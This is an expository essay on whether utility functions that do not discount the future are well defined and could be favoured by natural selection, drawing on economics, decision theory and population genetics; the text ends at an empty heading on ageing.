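# Utility functions that weigh the distant future equally, and whether evolution could select for them

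## The question and the terms it needs

Discounting the future means giving an outcome less weight the later it arrives. People and many other animals do this. In principle, an agent could instead care equally about an outcome today and the same outcome centuries away. Evolutionary biology, economics and decision theory all bear on whether such preferences could persist among competitors who discount, and on what kind of selection that would require.

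Two types of family live in a hypothetical valley, and children inherit their parents' type. Patient families value a benefit to the valley in 500 years as much as the same benefit today. Impatient families discount it by 1% a year, so they value it about 1/145 as much. Any family can clear a hillside for crops or plant slow-growing trees that will be worth far more in 500 years. Which type is left after a very long time?

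Either side is easy to argue. The impatient families eat better now, raise more children, and may fill the valley before the trees mature. But if the patient families survive until then, their descendants may own a forest, or everyone's descendants may be able to take from it.

### An argument about catastrophe

The question took this form in 2009, in an online argument about the risks that rational agents accept. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders reportedly put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million, and they went ahead. Each of them would lose perhaps thirty years of life if the atmosphere ignited, and about as much if the enemy won the war and killed them, which was far more likely, so the test was a good bet for each of them. If somebody takes a bet like that once a century, life lasts about 33 million years on average before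 one goes wrong. If the number of such bets doubles every century, the average drops to roughly 2,000 years.

The bettors in this argument maximize expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and a maximizer picks the option with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. If the end of the world has zero utility, a maximizer will accept a chance of almost one percent that the world ends in return for a one percent gain in utility.

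The expected loss from a gamble then depends heavily on how the utility function weighs future years. If an agent values every year of the world's survival equally and expects 33 million of them, a three-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of about 100 years. An agent that discounts at one percent a year values the entire future at about 100 times the present year, so its expected loss from the same gamble is equivalent to less than three hours of the present year.

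So a change in utility functions looks like a way out, and the 2009 argument included it in a list of possible escapes, along with spreading through space, technology that settles into a safe state, an end to conflict, and very long-lived agents who guard the future for their own sake. The argument included no direct reply to this escape, only replies to two related ideas. According to the first reply, agents who count benefits to others will lose out to selfish ones. According to the second, long-lived agents will still discount the future, probably exponentially, because it is uncertain. The argument also included the claim that evolution might shape how far an agent identifies with its descendants but could not help with time discounting. No derivation supported the claim about time discounting, and it was followed by an admission that there might be a way to make the escape work. Phil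 Goetz (2011) took up the discounting problem in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, calculating that exponential discounting makes even the settlement of a galaxy almost worthless.

Neither reply is strong as it stands. Selection favors agents whose offspring survive, and a parent that feeds its young will outbreed one that eats the food itself, so "selfish agents win" is false for at least some kinds of unselfishness. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to put less weight on an outcome that may never arrive, but not a reason to care less about that outcome if it does arrive.

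### Discounting and its causes

Economists usually write discounting into a model that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. An agent facing a stream of consumption c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on values it at

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …, with δ = 1/(1 + ρ).

Here u is the utility of one period's consumption. The discount factor δ is the weight on an outcome one period later relative to the same outcome now, and the discount rate ρ determines how fast that weight falls with delay. A discount factor of 1 means a discount rate of zero. Over long spans, small differences in the rate lead to very large differences in weight. After 500 years, the remaining weight is 0.61 at a rate of 0.1% a year and about one part in 39 billion at 5%.

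A single discount rate can combine several reasons for caring less about later outcomes. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will happen. They reserve "time preference" for a preference for utility now over utility later. This narrower notion is pure time preference, which means giving an outcome less weight only because it comes later. An agent's effective discount rate is the rate at which its choices trade later outcomes for sooner ones, whatever the cause.

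The distinction is older than the model. Frederick and colleagues quote the Scottish economist John Rae, who observed in 1834 that sailors and soldiers spend freely, as do Europeans in the West Indies and New Orleans, where the climate is deadly. He added that the same people live economically once they move to a healthy part of Europe. If Rae was right, much of their impatience was a response to danger, because a pure preference for the present would have persisted after the move.

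*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a selfish individual who has no pure time preference but faces a constant chance m of dying in each period and a constant chance M that the whole species dies out. The weight on utility t periods ahead is then (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ, and the effective discount rate is close to m + M. If m is one percent a year and M is a tenth of a percent, utility 50 years ahead gets a weight of 0.58, which an observer who saw only the person's choices might well call short-sighted.

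A non-discounting agent is therefore an agent with no pure time preference, though it still allows for the chance that an outcome never arrives. The patient families in the valley should plant fewer trees if fire is likely to destroy them. If the risk is one in a thousand a year, the forest has a 61 percent chance of reaching its 500th year, so they should value it at 61 percent of a forest today. A pure time preference of a tenth of a percent a year would give the same weight.

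### Fitness and invasion

The question "Which type is left?" is about fitness, the long-run rate at which a heritable type multiplies relative to its competitors. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example in which asexual individuals choose between two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. A type with an inborn preference for A averages 5/3 offspring, and a type that prefers B averages 4/3.

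Suppose one individual in a million in a large population prefers A, and each generation multiplies the ratio of A-types to B-types by 5/4. After 40 generations, the A-types are still less than one percent of the population. They make up about 40 percent after 60 generations and 98 percent after 80. A food shortage that reduces both types by the same proportion doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the ratio. With an advantage of one percent instead of 25, the A-types would still come to equal the B-types in number, but it would take nearly 1,400 generations.

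In the reverse case, a rare B-type in a population of A-types loses a fifth of its relative numbers every generation, so it can't spread. A type is evolutionarily stable if, once common, no rare alternative can displace it. This is a much stronger condition than beating one rival. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, applied the idea to discounting, defining time preferences as being in evolutionary equilibrium when selection could not favour any mutation that changes them.

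This raises two questions about non-discounting agents. Could a few of them invade a population of discounters? Could a population of them, however it arose, keep discounters out? The answers can differ, because a type that could not invade may still be able to resist invasion once it is common.

Individuals can also inherit a rule for responding to conditions, rather than a fixed discount rate. Robson and Robalino show that when conditions vary and individuals can detect signs of the change, a type that adjusts its choices outgrows types that always make the same choice. Their biological example is the North American red squirrel, whose females moved their first births 18 days earlier when spruce cones became plentiful. A creature that is impatient in dangerous places and patient in safe ones may therefore have the same disposition in both, as Rae's soldiers perhaps did.

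### Intrinsic and instrumental discounting

Selection acts on behavior, and agents with very different goals can behave the same way. For example, an agent that cares only about how much money it will have in 100 years, and can earn five percent a year on savings, will choose $100 today over $104 next year. By the target date, the $100 will have grown to about $13,150 and the $104 to about $13,025. If the later offer is $106, the agent will wait. An agent that discounts money at five percent a year out of impatience would make the same choice in every such case.

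The impatient agent discounts intrinsically, meaning that it has a pure time preference. The other discounts instrumentally, because it can use early money to make more money later. In *Against Discount Rates*, Yudkowsky (2008) likewise distinguishes a discount rate in an agent's pure preferences from a "pseudo-discount rate" that comes from inflation, returns on other investments or possible catastrophes. In a comment on *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a reader treats the two agents as rival hypotheses about a group of investors, and points out that the investors' near-term trades favour neither hypothesis.

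Whether there is then any fact about which utility function the investors have depends on what "utility" means. Robson and Robalino distinguish a utility function that only summarizes choices from one that exists as brain activity and drives them. (They mention, more tentatively, a further sense in which utility is also felt as pleasure.) If utility only summarizes choices, two agents who always choose alike have the same preferences, and no further fact distinguishes their utility functions. If utility is activity in the brain, their utility functions may differ even though they choose alike.

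The two agents will not act alike forever. Instrumental discounting lasts only as long as the opportunities that motivate it. If savings stop earning a return, the agent focused on year 100 becomes indifferent between $100 now and $100 next year, while the impatient agent still wants the money now. They also act differently when no investment can make up for a loss. If both learn that some convenience today will destroy everything, including their holdings, in 90 years, the impatient agent discounts the disaster to about one percent of its size, while the other gives full weight to losing all it cares about. The difference therefore matters for the argument about catastrophe, even though a century of ordinary trading might never reveal it.

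The same comment adds a complicating case in which the far-sighted investors build successors that hold the discounted values as plain wants, and never tell them about the distant purchase those values serve. The successors prefer money now and know of no further reason for that preference. By their own motives they discount intrinsically, even though the investors' plan gave no weight to earliness for its own sake. Natural selection could have produced impatient creatures in much the same way.

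### What selection favours and what a mind values

Whether anyone ought to discount the future is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky compares pure time preference to racial discrimination. He calculates that at a discount rate of five percent a year, saving one man from being burned at the stake in 1600 would have outweighed the lives of more than 1.2 billion people in 2008. In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, Callender (2022) reports that philosophers commonly dismiss discounting the future as irrational, while economists hold that it can be rational if it is exponential, because an agent who discounts in any other pattern may reverse its own plans as time passes. He thinks the two camps disagree less than they seem to. No finding about evolution, even that discounters outbreed everyone else, would settle whether they are right to discount.

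"Evolution discounts the future" can mean either of the two remaining factual claims. The first is about selection. Selection has no foresight, so in this sense the phrase means that types that trade late benefits for early ones at a certain rate outgrow types that trade at other rates. Robson and Samuelson (2009) make a claim of this sort in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*. They find that when all risk strikes individuals independently, selection favours agents who discount at the population's growth rate plus its death rate.

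Or it may be a claim about what goes on in an evolved mind, in which case the link to fitness is looser than one might expect. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people have utility for anything other than descendants if evolutionary success is measured by descendants. Robson and Robalino answer by comparing evolution to a firm's owner and the individual to its manager. The individual knows local conditions that change too fast for selection to track, such as where the food is today. Selection has in effect sampled the experience of many generations, which no individual can do. It is therefore efficient for individuals to have built-in wants for food and sex but to work out for themselves how to get them.

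A creature that wanted only offspring, and had to learn from its own results what produces them, would often draw the wrong conclusion. For example, an individual might try each of the earlier options A and B once, keep whichever gave more offspring, and toss a coin if they tied. It gets two offspring from A and one from B with probability 4/9. The options tie with probability 4/9, and it then picks A half the time. It therefore settles on A only two-thirds of the time, so a type with an inborn preference for A will multiply faster.

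Hanson (2021) says in *On Evolved Values* that evolved brains should act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and valued having many descendants, but only in the environments where they evolved. In other environments, creatures keep the same wants, but acting on them may no longer increase fitness. A process that favours long-run growth could therefore produce a creature that feels nothing about the year 2500.

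Benefits that take 500 years to arrive fit this arrangement poorly. Nobody lives long enough to see whether the trees helped, so nobody can learn to plant them by trial and error. Selection could build in a taste for planting, but only if the same kind of long-term gamble recurred over many multiples of 500 years and the planters' own descendants received enough of the benefit. Otherwise, planting would have to come from reasoning, by a mind that already cares about its distant descendants, for whatever reason, and works out that they will need a forest.

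## Whether a utility function without discounting is well defined

A mind that cares about its distant descendants still has to compare plans, and it may not be able to do so by adding up utility over an endless future. Suppose a family can build terraces, which yield 2 units of utility a year forever, or plant a forest, which yields nothing for 50 years and 3 units a year after that. If the family discounts the future at 1% a year, it values the terraces at 202 units and the forest at 184, so it builds the terraces. If it doesn't discount, both totals are infinite. So is the total for a plan that yields 1 unit a year, although that plan is plainly worse than the terraces.

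An agent that can compare plans may still find that none of them is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives an example, which it attributes to David Gale, in which infinitely many generations must share a cake that never spoils. Each extra slice adds less utility than the one before, so moving some cake from a generation with more to a generation with less is always an improvement. Any unequal split can therefore be improved, but an equal split among infinitely many generations gives everyone nothing, which is the worst plan of all.

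A steady risk of catastrophe removes both problems. If the valley has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of burning down for good, the patient family can expect about 1,000 more years, so the terraces are worth 2,000 and the forest about 2,850. This works only if the risk doesn't fade too quickly. If it halves every century, the valley has about an 82 percent chance of never burning, which makes both totals infinite again.

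### Ways to compare endless plans

The family could stop counting at some date, but its choice would then depend on the date. Over 100 years the terraces yield 200 and the forest 150, while over 200 years the terraces yield 400 and the forest 450. The end date also distorts earlier choices. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) points out that a planner with a horizon of one century will concentrate consumption toward the end and run the capital stock down to zero. The patient family would likewise fell its whole forest in the last year. It could promise to leave some trees standing, but to decide how many, it would have to value the years after the end date.

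Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and found a way to avoid it in some cases. He assumed that utility has an upper limit, which he named Bliss, and added up how far each plan falls short of it. Suppose Bliss is 10 units a year. One plan falls short by 4 units in the first year, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and so on, for a total of 8. Another falls short by 5, then 1, then 0.2 and so on, for a total of 6.25, so it is better, even though both plans have infinite total utility. The method works only for plans that approach Bliss fast enough. If the shortfalls are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink toward zero but their sum is still infinite.

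In 1965 several growth theorists, including Christian von Weizsäcker, proposed a more general rule, the overtaking criterion. An agent keeps a running total of utility for each plan, and one plan beats another if its total is never lower from some year on. Both the forest's total and the terraces' total grow without limit, but the forest's catches up in year 150 and stays ahead, so the patient family plants the forest.

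Some pairs of plans still have no ranking. If one plan yields 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and another yields 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, the plan with the higher running total changes every year. The criterion also isn't quite indifferent to timing, since it ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, although the second stream is the first delayed by a year. The gaps in the ranking may do little harm in practice. *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell 2005) reports that in Koopmans's growth model, without population weighting, any path the planner can't rank is infinitely worse than any path the planner can rank.

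The long-run average is easier to calculate. It is 2 for the terraces and 3 for the forest, because 50 barren years make no difference to an average over an endless future. But a million barren years would make no difference either, so an agent that maximizes the average will sacrifice any number of generations for a slight permanent gain. Shiell describes a compromise by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, who scores plans by a weighted mix of discounted utility and the long-run average. Neither the present nor the far future alone then determines the choice, but the score still doesn't treat generations equally.

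Or the family might care only about a final state, such as how much timber is standing in year 500, in which case it compares two finite numbers. In a comment on *Rationalists don't care about the future*, Goetz suggested that genes are roughly like this, since the genes we see are the ones that eventually became common in the population. Another commenter replied that genes are lucky if they can influence even two generations ahead.

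Fitness shows how both commenters can be partly right. A lineage's final size is its starting size multiplied by its growth in every generation, so a doubling in the hundredth generation contributes as much as a doubling in the first. Fitness is the long-run average of this growth, which is finite even for a lineage that lasts forever. An agent that valued only its type's long-run growth rate would therefore have a well-defined utility function without discounting. It might still act impatiently, because offspring born earlier can reproduce sooner.

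### Treating all generations equally

No rule can rank every infinite stream of utility while meeting two requirements that seem modest. The first is that a stream is better than another if it gives one generation more utility and no generation less. The second is that rearranging which generation gets which utility makes no difference, so that no generation is favored. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … show the conflict. The second stream is better by the first requirement, because it gives the second generation more and no generation less. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and by the second requirement they must be equally good.

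One response is to require indifference only when finitely many generations trade places. According to Shiell, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings of this kind exist. But the proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that can be used to prove that something exists without showing how to construct it, so nobody can write the ranking down and use it.

A utility function must assign a number to each stream, not just rank them. Koopmans showed in 1960, and Peter Diamond in 1965, that modest conditions on these numbers rule out treating all generations equally. Diamond's version, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, requires that helping one generation without hurting any raise the number, and that streams that differ only slightly get numbers that differ only slightly.

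Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such function exists even without the second condition. For each real number between 0 and 1, they constructed a pair of streams, one slightly better than the other. Suppose a function gives a stream the same value when finitely many generations trade places, and a higher value when someone is better off and no one is worse off. Then the two values in each pair are the endpoints of an interval, and none of these intervals overlap. But the number line has room for only countably many separate intervals, and there are uncountably many real numbers between 0 and 1, so the function can't exist.

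These theorems are about functions that cover every conceivable stream. The patient family has a much shorter list of plans, and it can compare terraces with a forest by the overtaking criterion. Selection can act on a preference that ranks only the options an agent actually meets, and those may not include the streams that cause the problems.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent's preferences can also fail by changing over time. Suppose someone weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + 0.2t). This person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since the discounted values are 15.3 and 14.3. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and the $110 is a day away, with a discounted value of 91.7, so the person takes the $100.

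The economist Robert Strotz asked in 1955 which agents will follow through on their original plans even if they keep re-evaluating them. Suppose the weight on a reward depends only on its delay t, and call it d(t). Today, the weight on day 31 relative to day 30 is d(31)/d(30). When day 30 arrives, that ratio is d(1)/d(0). For the agent never to change its mind, the two ratios must be equal, and the same must hold for every other pair of consecutive days. Each extra day of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same factor δ, so d(t) = δᵗ, which is exponential discounting.

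This argument doesn't require δ to be less than 1. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* notes that an agent who doesn't discount at all is a constant discounter with a rate of zero, and so is also consistent. Strotz's result is therefore a reason to avoid discounting at a non-constant rate, but not a reason to discount.

The same paper also separates exponential discounting from sticking to earlier preferences, two conditions that people often confuse. Someone may take $100 today over $120 next week, yet be willing to wait the extra week if both payments are a year away. That pattern isn't exponential, but the person reverses their preference only if they no longer want to wait when the year is up.

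Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out what is possible when the weights can depend on the agent's age as well as on the delay. Let dₜᵏ be the weight that the agent at time k puts on a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is consistent exactly when

dₜᵏ = αₖdₜ¹ for every t from k onward,

where αₖ is a number that doesn't depend on t. In other words, the agent may start with any schedule of weights on future dates, but it must keep that schedule, apart from multiplying all the weights by a common factor. A family that counts every year until 2500 equally and ignores everything later is consistent. A family that always counts the next 500 years is not, because its end date keeps moving.

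Goetz defended exponential discounting as the only self-consistent kind. In the comments on his post, Steve Rayhawk replied that the proof covers only agents who must keep restarting their weights from the present moment. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which came out two months later, settles the argument in Rayhawk's favor.

### Waiting forever

Consistency doesn't guarantee that an agent will ever receive a reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two steps, and so on, but can collect only once. If it considers only the current step and the next, it always plans to collect at the next step. When it gets there, the step after that looks better, so it waits forever and receives nothing.

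They use this example to show the danger of inconsistency, but even a perfectly consistent agent with no discounting has no best plan here. Collecting one step later is always better, yet never collecting is worst of all. The overtaking criterion doesn't solve this, because it also ranks each longer wait above the shorter ones. Bounding the reward doesn't solve it either, since the reward in this example never exceeds 1.

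An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 does collect the reward. It values the first four opportunities at 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, so it waits two steps and takes 3/4. A non-discounting agent would do the same if the reward had a 10 percent chance of vanishing at each step. If the risk were smaller, it would wait longer, but not forever.

Whole economies can have the same problem. Shiell explains what Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". It arises when a planner gives every person's utility equal weight and the population grows at a constant rate. If people save now, a later generation can use up the savings in one splurge, and the later the splurge, the more people share in it. Postponing it always raises total utility, so in the limit the planner saves everything. In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans gives the example of a population that grows by 3% a year,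 where a best plan exists only if the discount rate is at least 3%. A decade earlier, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he had found that the smallest rate that works is zero if the planner adds up utility per person without weighting by population.

An agent without discounting need not postpone everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an economy in which capital earns a constant return and each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the last. Let σ be the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when consumption rises by 1%. If σ is greater than 1, the best plan without discounting is to save a fixed share 1/σ of output. With σ = 2 and a return of 5% a year, people save half of what they produce, and their consumption grows by 2.5% a year. But with σ = 1, the same return and a discount rate of 0.1%, the best plan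 is to save 98% of output, which the entry calls outlandish.

An agent that wants to consume but never does fails by its own standard, but selection can still favor it. A family that replants all the grain it doesn't need to stay alive never holds a feast, but it soon has more grain than any neighbor who does. If more grain means more children, its descendants will eventually outnumber the neighbors'. Investors who save almost everything may come to hold most of the wealth for the same reason. An agent whose goal is growth in numbers or wealth succeeds by its own standard in each year that it grows, so it isn't postponing anything.

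How postponement affects an agent's number of descendants depends on whether the thing being postponed is needed for growth. For example, a creature may leave more descendants if it puts off feasting, but it will leave none if it puts off breeding forever.

### Expansion through space

In *Rationalists don't care about the future*, Goetz considers an agent that does discount the future, exponentially. He imagines a civilization that spreads from the center of the galaxy at the speed of light. He models the galaxy as a flat disc 100,000 light-years across with 100 billion stars, and assumes that utility in each year is proportional to the number of stars the civilization holds. Early on, that number is about 120t² after t years. He bases the discount rate on investment returns, which he says double money every ten years, so the weight on utility halves every ten years.

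The discounted total is proportional to the integral of t²e^(−at), where a is 0.1 ln 2, or about 0.069. Over all time, this integral is 2/a³, or about 6,006. The first ten years contribute only about 200, or 3.3% of the total, and the years after them contribute 5,805. Goetz swapped the two contributions and concluded that everything after the first ten years accounts for only 3.3%.

The commenter Dreaded_Anomaly gave the correct percentage in the thread. Goetz thought it failed a sanity check because the weights halve every ten years, but the number of stars at first grows much faster than the weights fall, so discounted utility doesn't peak until around year 29. About a third of the total comes after year 50, and 3% after year 100.

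His broad conclusion still holds after the correction, because only about 0.01% of the total comes after year 200, when the civilization has barely begun to settle the galaxy. He also considers minds that run 100 times faster than ours and discount by their own sense of time. He correctly calculates that about 2 parts in 10²⁷ of their utility comes after the first ten years.

Several commenters thought the conclusion counted against Goetz's assumptions. Manfred pointed out that people do care about what happens in 50 years, and took the result as a reason to reject exponential discounting. Another, gjm, complained that Goetz had used a lot of algebra to show the familiar fact that exponential decay beats polynomial growth, and had left "don't discount exponentially" off his list of ways to avoid the conclusion. Yudkowsky replied that rational agents can care about whatever they like.

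A more damaging objection is that the discount rate doesn't fit the scenario. Investment returns may be an instrumental reason to discount, but one commenter observed that physics won't allow exponential returns forever. In Goetz's model, the number of stars grows by about 2% a year in year 100 and only 0.2% in year 1,000. If the discount rate always equaled this growth rate, the weight on year t would fall in proportion to 1/t², which exactly cancels the growth in stars, so every year of the early expansion would count equally.

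Other commenters asked what would happen if the limits on growth were wrong. If utility had even a 1% chance of growing forever by 7.2% a year, which is as fast as Goetz's weights fall, the expected discounted total would be infinite. Discounting therefore guarantees a finite total only when utility grows more slowly than the discount rate.

Goetz conceded that caring fully about the future is also a problem, because the distant future then overwhelms the present. In his galaxy example, the civilization holds every star after 50,000 years, and if it lasts forever and doesn't discount, its total utility is infinite. By the overtaking criterion, starting a year late loses it 100 billion star-years, which is a finite loss. A one-in-a-million chance of never starting is worse than any finite delay. A non-discounting agent should therefore accept a delay of a million years to remove that chance,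 and if a new risk always turns up, it may never set out.

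## Models of one lifetime: how selection weighs early and late births

A parent that delays a birth by a year may die first. If the population is growing, the later offspring also makes up a smaller share of it. Robson and Samuelson derive an exact discount rate from these two effects for the case in which every risk strikes individuals independently.

### Births and survival by age

In this model, individuals inherit a schedule of births x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, where x₂ is the expected number of offspring at age two. Everyone breeds at the start of each year, and each individual, newborns included, then survives to the next year with probability S. The population is large enough that luck averages out. The model ignores sexual reproduction, in which each child inherits only half of a parent's genes.

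Suppose a creature has one expected birth at age one, two at age two and none after that, and S is 0.5. A population of 200 one-year-olds and 100 two-year-olds then produces 400 newborns. Half of the newborns survive to become 200 one-year-olds, and half of the original one-year-olds survive to become 100 two-year-olds, so the population stays the same size.

A table called a Leslie matrix contains everything needed for this calculation:

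| | One-year-olds next year | Two-year-olds next year |
|---|---|---|
| Left by each one-year-old | Sx₁ = 0.5 | S = 0.5 |
| Left by each two-year-old | Sx₂ = 1 | 0 |

Under mild conditions, repeating the calculation for each year leads to a fixed mix of ages, whatever the starting mix. The population then multiplies by the same factor φ every year. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and its logarithm is the type's fitness.

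To see how φ depends on the schedule, let B be the number of births this year in a population that has settled down. There were B/φ births a year ago, B/φ² births two years ago, and so on. Of those born two years ago, a fraction S² are still alive, and each now has x₂ offspring. Adding up the offspring of every age group gives

B = x₁S(B/φ) + x₂S²(B/φ²) + x₃S³(B/φ³) + …

and dividing by B gives the characteristic equation

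1 = x₁(S/φ) + x₂(S/φ)² + x₃(S/φ)³ + …

For the creature above, φ is 1 and S/φ is 1/2, and the equation holds because 1/2 + 2/4 = 1.

If a mutation changes the schedule so that the right side exceeds 1 at the old value of φ, the mutant must have a higher φ, so it spreads. Selection therefore favors the schedule with the larger sum of births, where the births at each age are weighted by a power of S/φ. This is exponential discounting with a discount factor of S/φ. The discount rate is ln φ − ln S, which is the population's growth rate plus its death rate.

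An animal with a fixed birth schedule doesn't need preferences, so Robson and Samuelson also let each newborn draw its own set of possible schedules, some better than others. Selection then favors individuals that choose among their schedules as if they discounted at this one rate.

### A trade between two years

Suppose a mutant gives up 0.1 births at one age in return for more births a year later, in a species with S = 0.97. To break even, it needs 0.1 × φ/S later births. In a stationary population φ is 1, so it needs 0.1031. An agent that values every birth equally, whenever it occurs, would demand the same number, because it has a 3% chance of dying before the later births.

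If the population grows by 1% a year, the mutant needs 0.1041 later births to keep its share of the population. The agent still requires only 0.1031, because growth in the rest of the population doesn't change how many offspring it can expect. If it can get 0.1036, it accepts and has more expected offspring than before, but its type becomes a smaller part of the population.

| Population change per year | Later births needed to replace 0.1 births now | A non-discounting agent, which asks for 0.1031 |
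|---|---|---|
| −4% | 0.0990 | refuses some winning trades |
| −1% | 0.1021 | refuses some winning trades |
| 0 | 0.1031 | chooses correctly |
| +1% | 0.1041 | accepts some losing trades |
| +3% | 0.1062 | accepts some losing trades |

When a population is shrinking, a later birth makes up a larger part of it. Selection then favors negative pure time preference, which means giving later births more weight than earlier ones, before adjusting for the risk that the parent dies first. If the population's rate of decline exceeds the death rate, a chance of giving birth now is worth less than the same chance next year, even though the parent may not live that long. Bega and Hadany (2026), in *Evolution of Senescence by Damage Accumulation That Accelerates With Age*, likewise find that early reproduction contributes more to fitness in growing populations and late reproduction more in declining ones.

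In a stationary population, a few non-discounting agents can invade a population of discounters. A discounter with a pure time preference of 1% a year turns down 0.1036 later births in favor of slightly fewer earlier ones, while a non-discounting agent takes the later births and multiplies faster. For the same reason, discounters can't invade once non-discounting agents are common. The spread of non-discounting agents may make the population grow for a while, until crowding stops the growth. Non-discounting agents have this advantage only if such close trades come up, because otherwise the two types behave alike and selection favors neither.

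Zero growth may sound like a special case, but it is close to the long-run average for any species that lasts. A population that grew by 0.01% a year for two million years would multiply by about 10⁸⁷. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates by Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan that human growth averaged about zero over roughly that period, while yearly mortality ranged from 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds. With no growth and only individual risk, selection would have favored effective discount rates of 1 to 4% a year. A non-discounting agent would produce those rates just by allowing for death. (Crashes that strike everyone at once can push the favored rate above this sum.)

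### When mortality changes

In Robson and Samuelson's model, selection need not favor more impatience in a more dangerous world, because a rise in the death rate can lower the growth rate by the same amount.

If S rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for the creature that breeds at ages one and two, the same 300 animals still produce 400 newborns, but now 240 of the newborns survive, along with 120 of the one-year-olds. The population grows by 20% and keeps the same mix of ages. S/φ is still 0.6/1.2 = 1/2, so a birth at age two still counts half as much as a birth at age one. The discount rate is still 69% a year, but 51 percentage points now come from mortality and 18 from growth, whereas before it all came from mortality.

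A non-discounting agent does respond to the change in S. It requires two births at age two in exchange for one birth at age one when S is 0.5, but only 1.67 when S is 0.6. Under selection, one birth at age one is still worth two at age two, so an agent that accepts 1.8 loses fitness.

The population can't grow by 20% a year for long, because crowding eventually stops it. If crowding kills animals of all ages equally, S falls back to 0.5, and it still takes two births at age two to make up for one lost at age one. If crowding reduces births instead, S stays at 0.6, births fall to about 0.76 at age one and 1.52 at age two, and 1.67 births at age two are enough. *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* (Dańko and colleagues, 2017) therefore restricts the result about mortality to crowding that acts uniformly on survival. The non-discounting agent chooses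 correctly in either case, since growth has stopped.

The result also requires that the danger affect the whole population. If one individual moves to a deadlier place, the population's growth rate barely changes, so nothing offsets the individual's higher chance of dying. Selection can then favor individuals who become impatient in dangerous places, like Rae's soldiers and sailors.

### Births and shares of the future

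Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, had most of this result by 1930. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (Fisher, 1930), he compares a birth to a loan of one life, which the borrower repays by having offspring. He then asks what interest rate would make the repayments worth exactly as much as the loan. If lₓ is the proportion of newborns who reach age x, and bₓ is the rate at which they reproduce at that age, the rate is the number m for which

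∫ e^(−mx) lₓbₓ dx = 1.

This is the characteristic equation in continuous time, where m is the population's growth rate. Fisher observed that human populations grow more slowly than money at interest. He also supposed that negative interest rates were "unknown to commerce," whereas m is negative in a declining population. Collins (2013) points out in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* that the passage predates modern economic theories of the subject by more than fifty years.

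Fisher used the same interest rate to define reproductive value, which is the present value of an individual's future offspring. For someone who has reached age x, it is

vₓ = (e^(mx)/lₓ) ∫ₓ^∞ e^(−mt) lₜbₜ dt.

Fisher calculated reproductive value for Australian women from the birth and death rates of about 1911, when the population growth rate was 1.231% a year. Reproductive value rises through childhood, as the risk of dying before having children falls, and peaks between 18 and 19. Fisher says it would have peaked as early as 16 without growth. Growth moves the peak later because it lowers the value of births more the further off they are, and a young girl's are further off than an older woman's.

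Fisher also described reproductive value in words, as the extent to which a person will contribute to the ancestry of future generations. Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen (2017), in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, found that this description matches his formula only when population growth is zero. They compare a 40-year-old in 1930 with a 40-year-old in 1958. If birth and death rates stay the same, the formula gives both the same value. But a population that grows by 1.231% a year is 41% larger after 28 years, so the later 40-year-old can expect to contribute a 29% smaller share of the distant population's ancestry.

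Crewe and colleagues keep the verbal definition of reproductive value. They fix the population's total at 1 every year and set each individual's value equal to the expected sum of its shares of its descendants' values, counting itself as a descendant if it survives. Each share counts in full no matter when the descendant is born, so population growth no longer requires a discount on later births.

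The earlier trade can therefore be described in two ways. In a population of one million that grows by 1% a year, 0.1 births now add 0.1 individuals to a million. An offer of 0.1041 births next year, with a 97% chance of living to have them, adds about 0.101 expected individuals to 1.01 million, which is the same share. Someone who counts births must discount the later ones by about 4%, while someone who counts expected shares of the distant population needs no discount because those shares already account for death and growth.

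An agent that cared only about its share of the population in 500 years would make the trades that selection favors, at any steady rate of growth. It would discount births only as a means to that end, as an investor with a distant target date discounts money. It would make the same trades if the target were 1,000 years away, because once the mix of ages settles, its expected share stays constant as long as its descendants do as well as average. So selection in a growing population works against agents that value births equally at all dates, but not against agents that value only their share of the distant future.

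### Ageing

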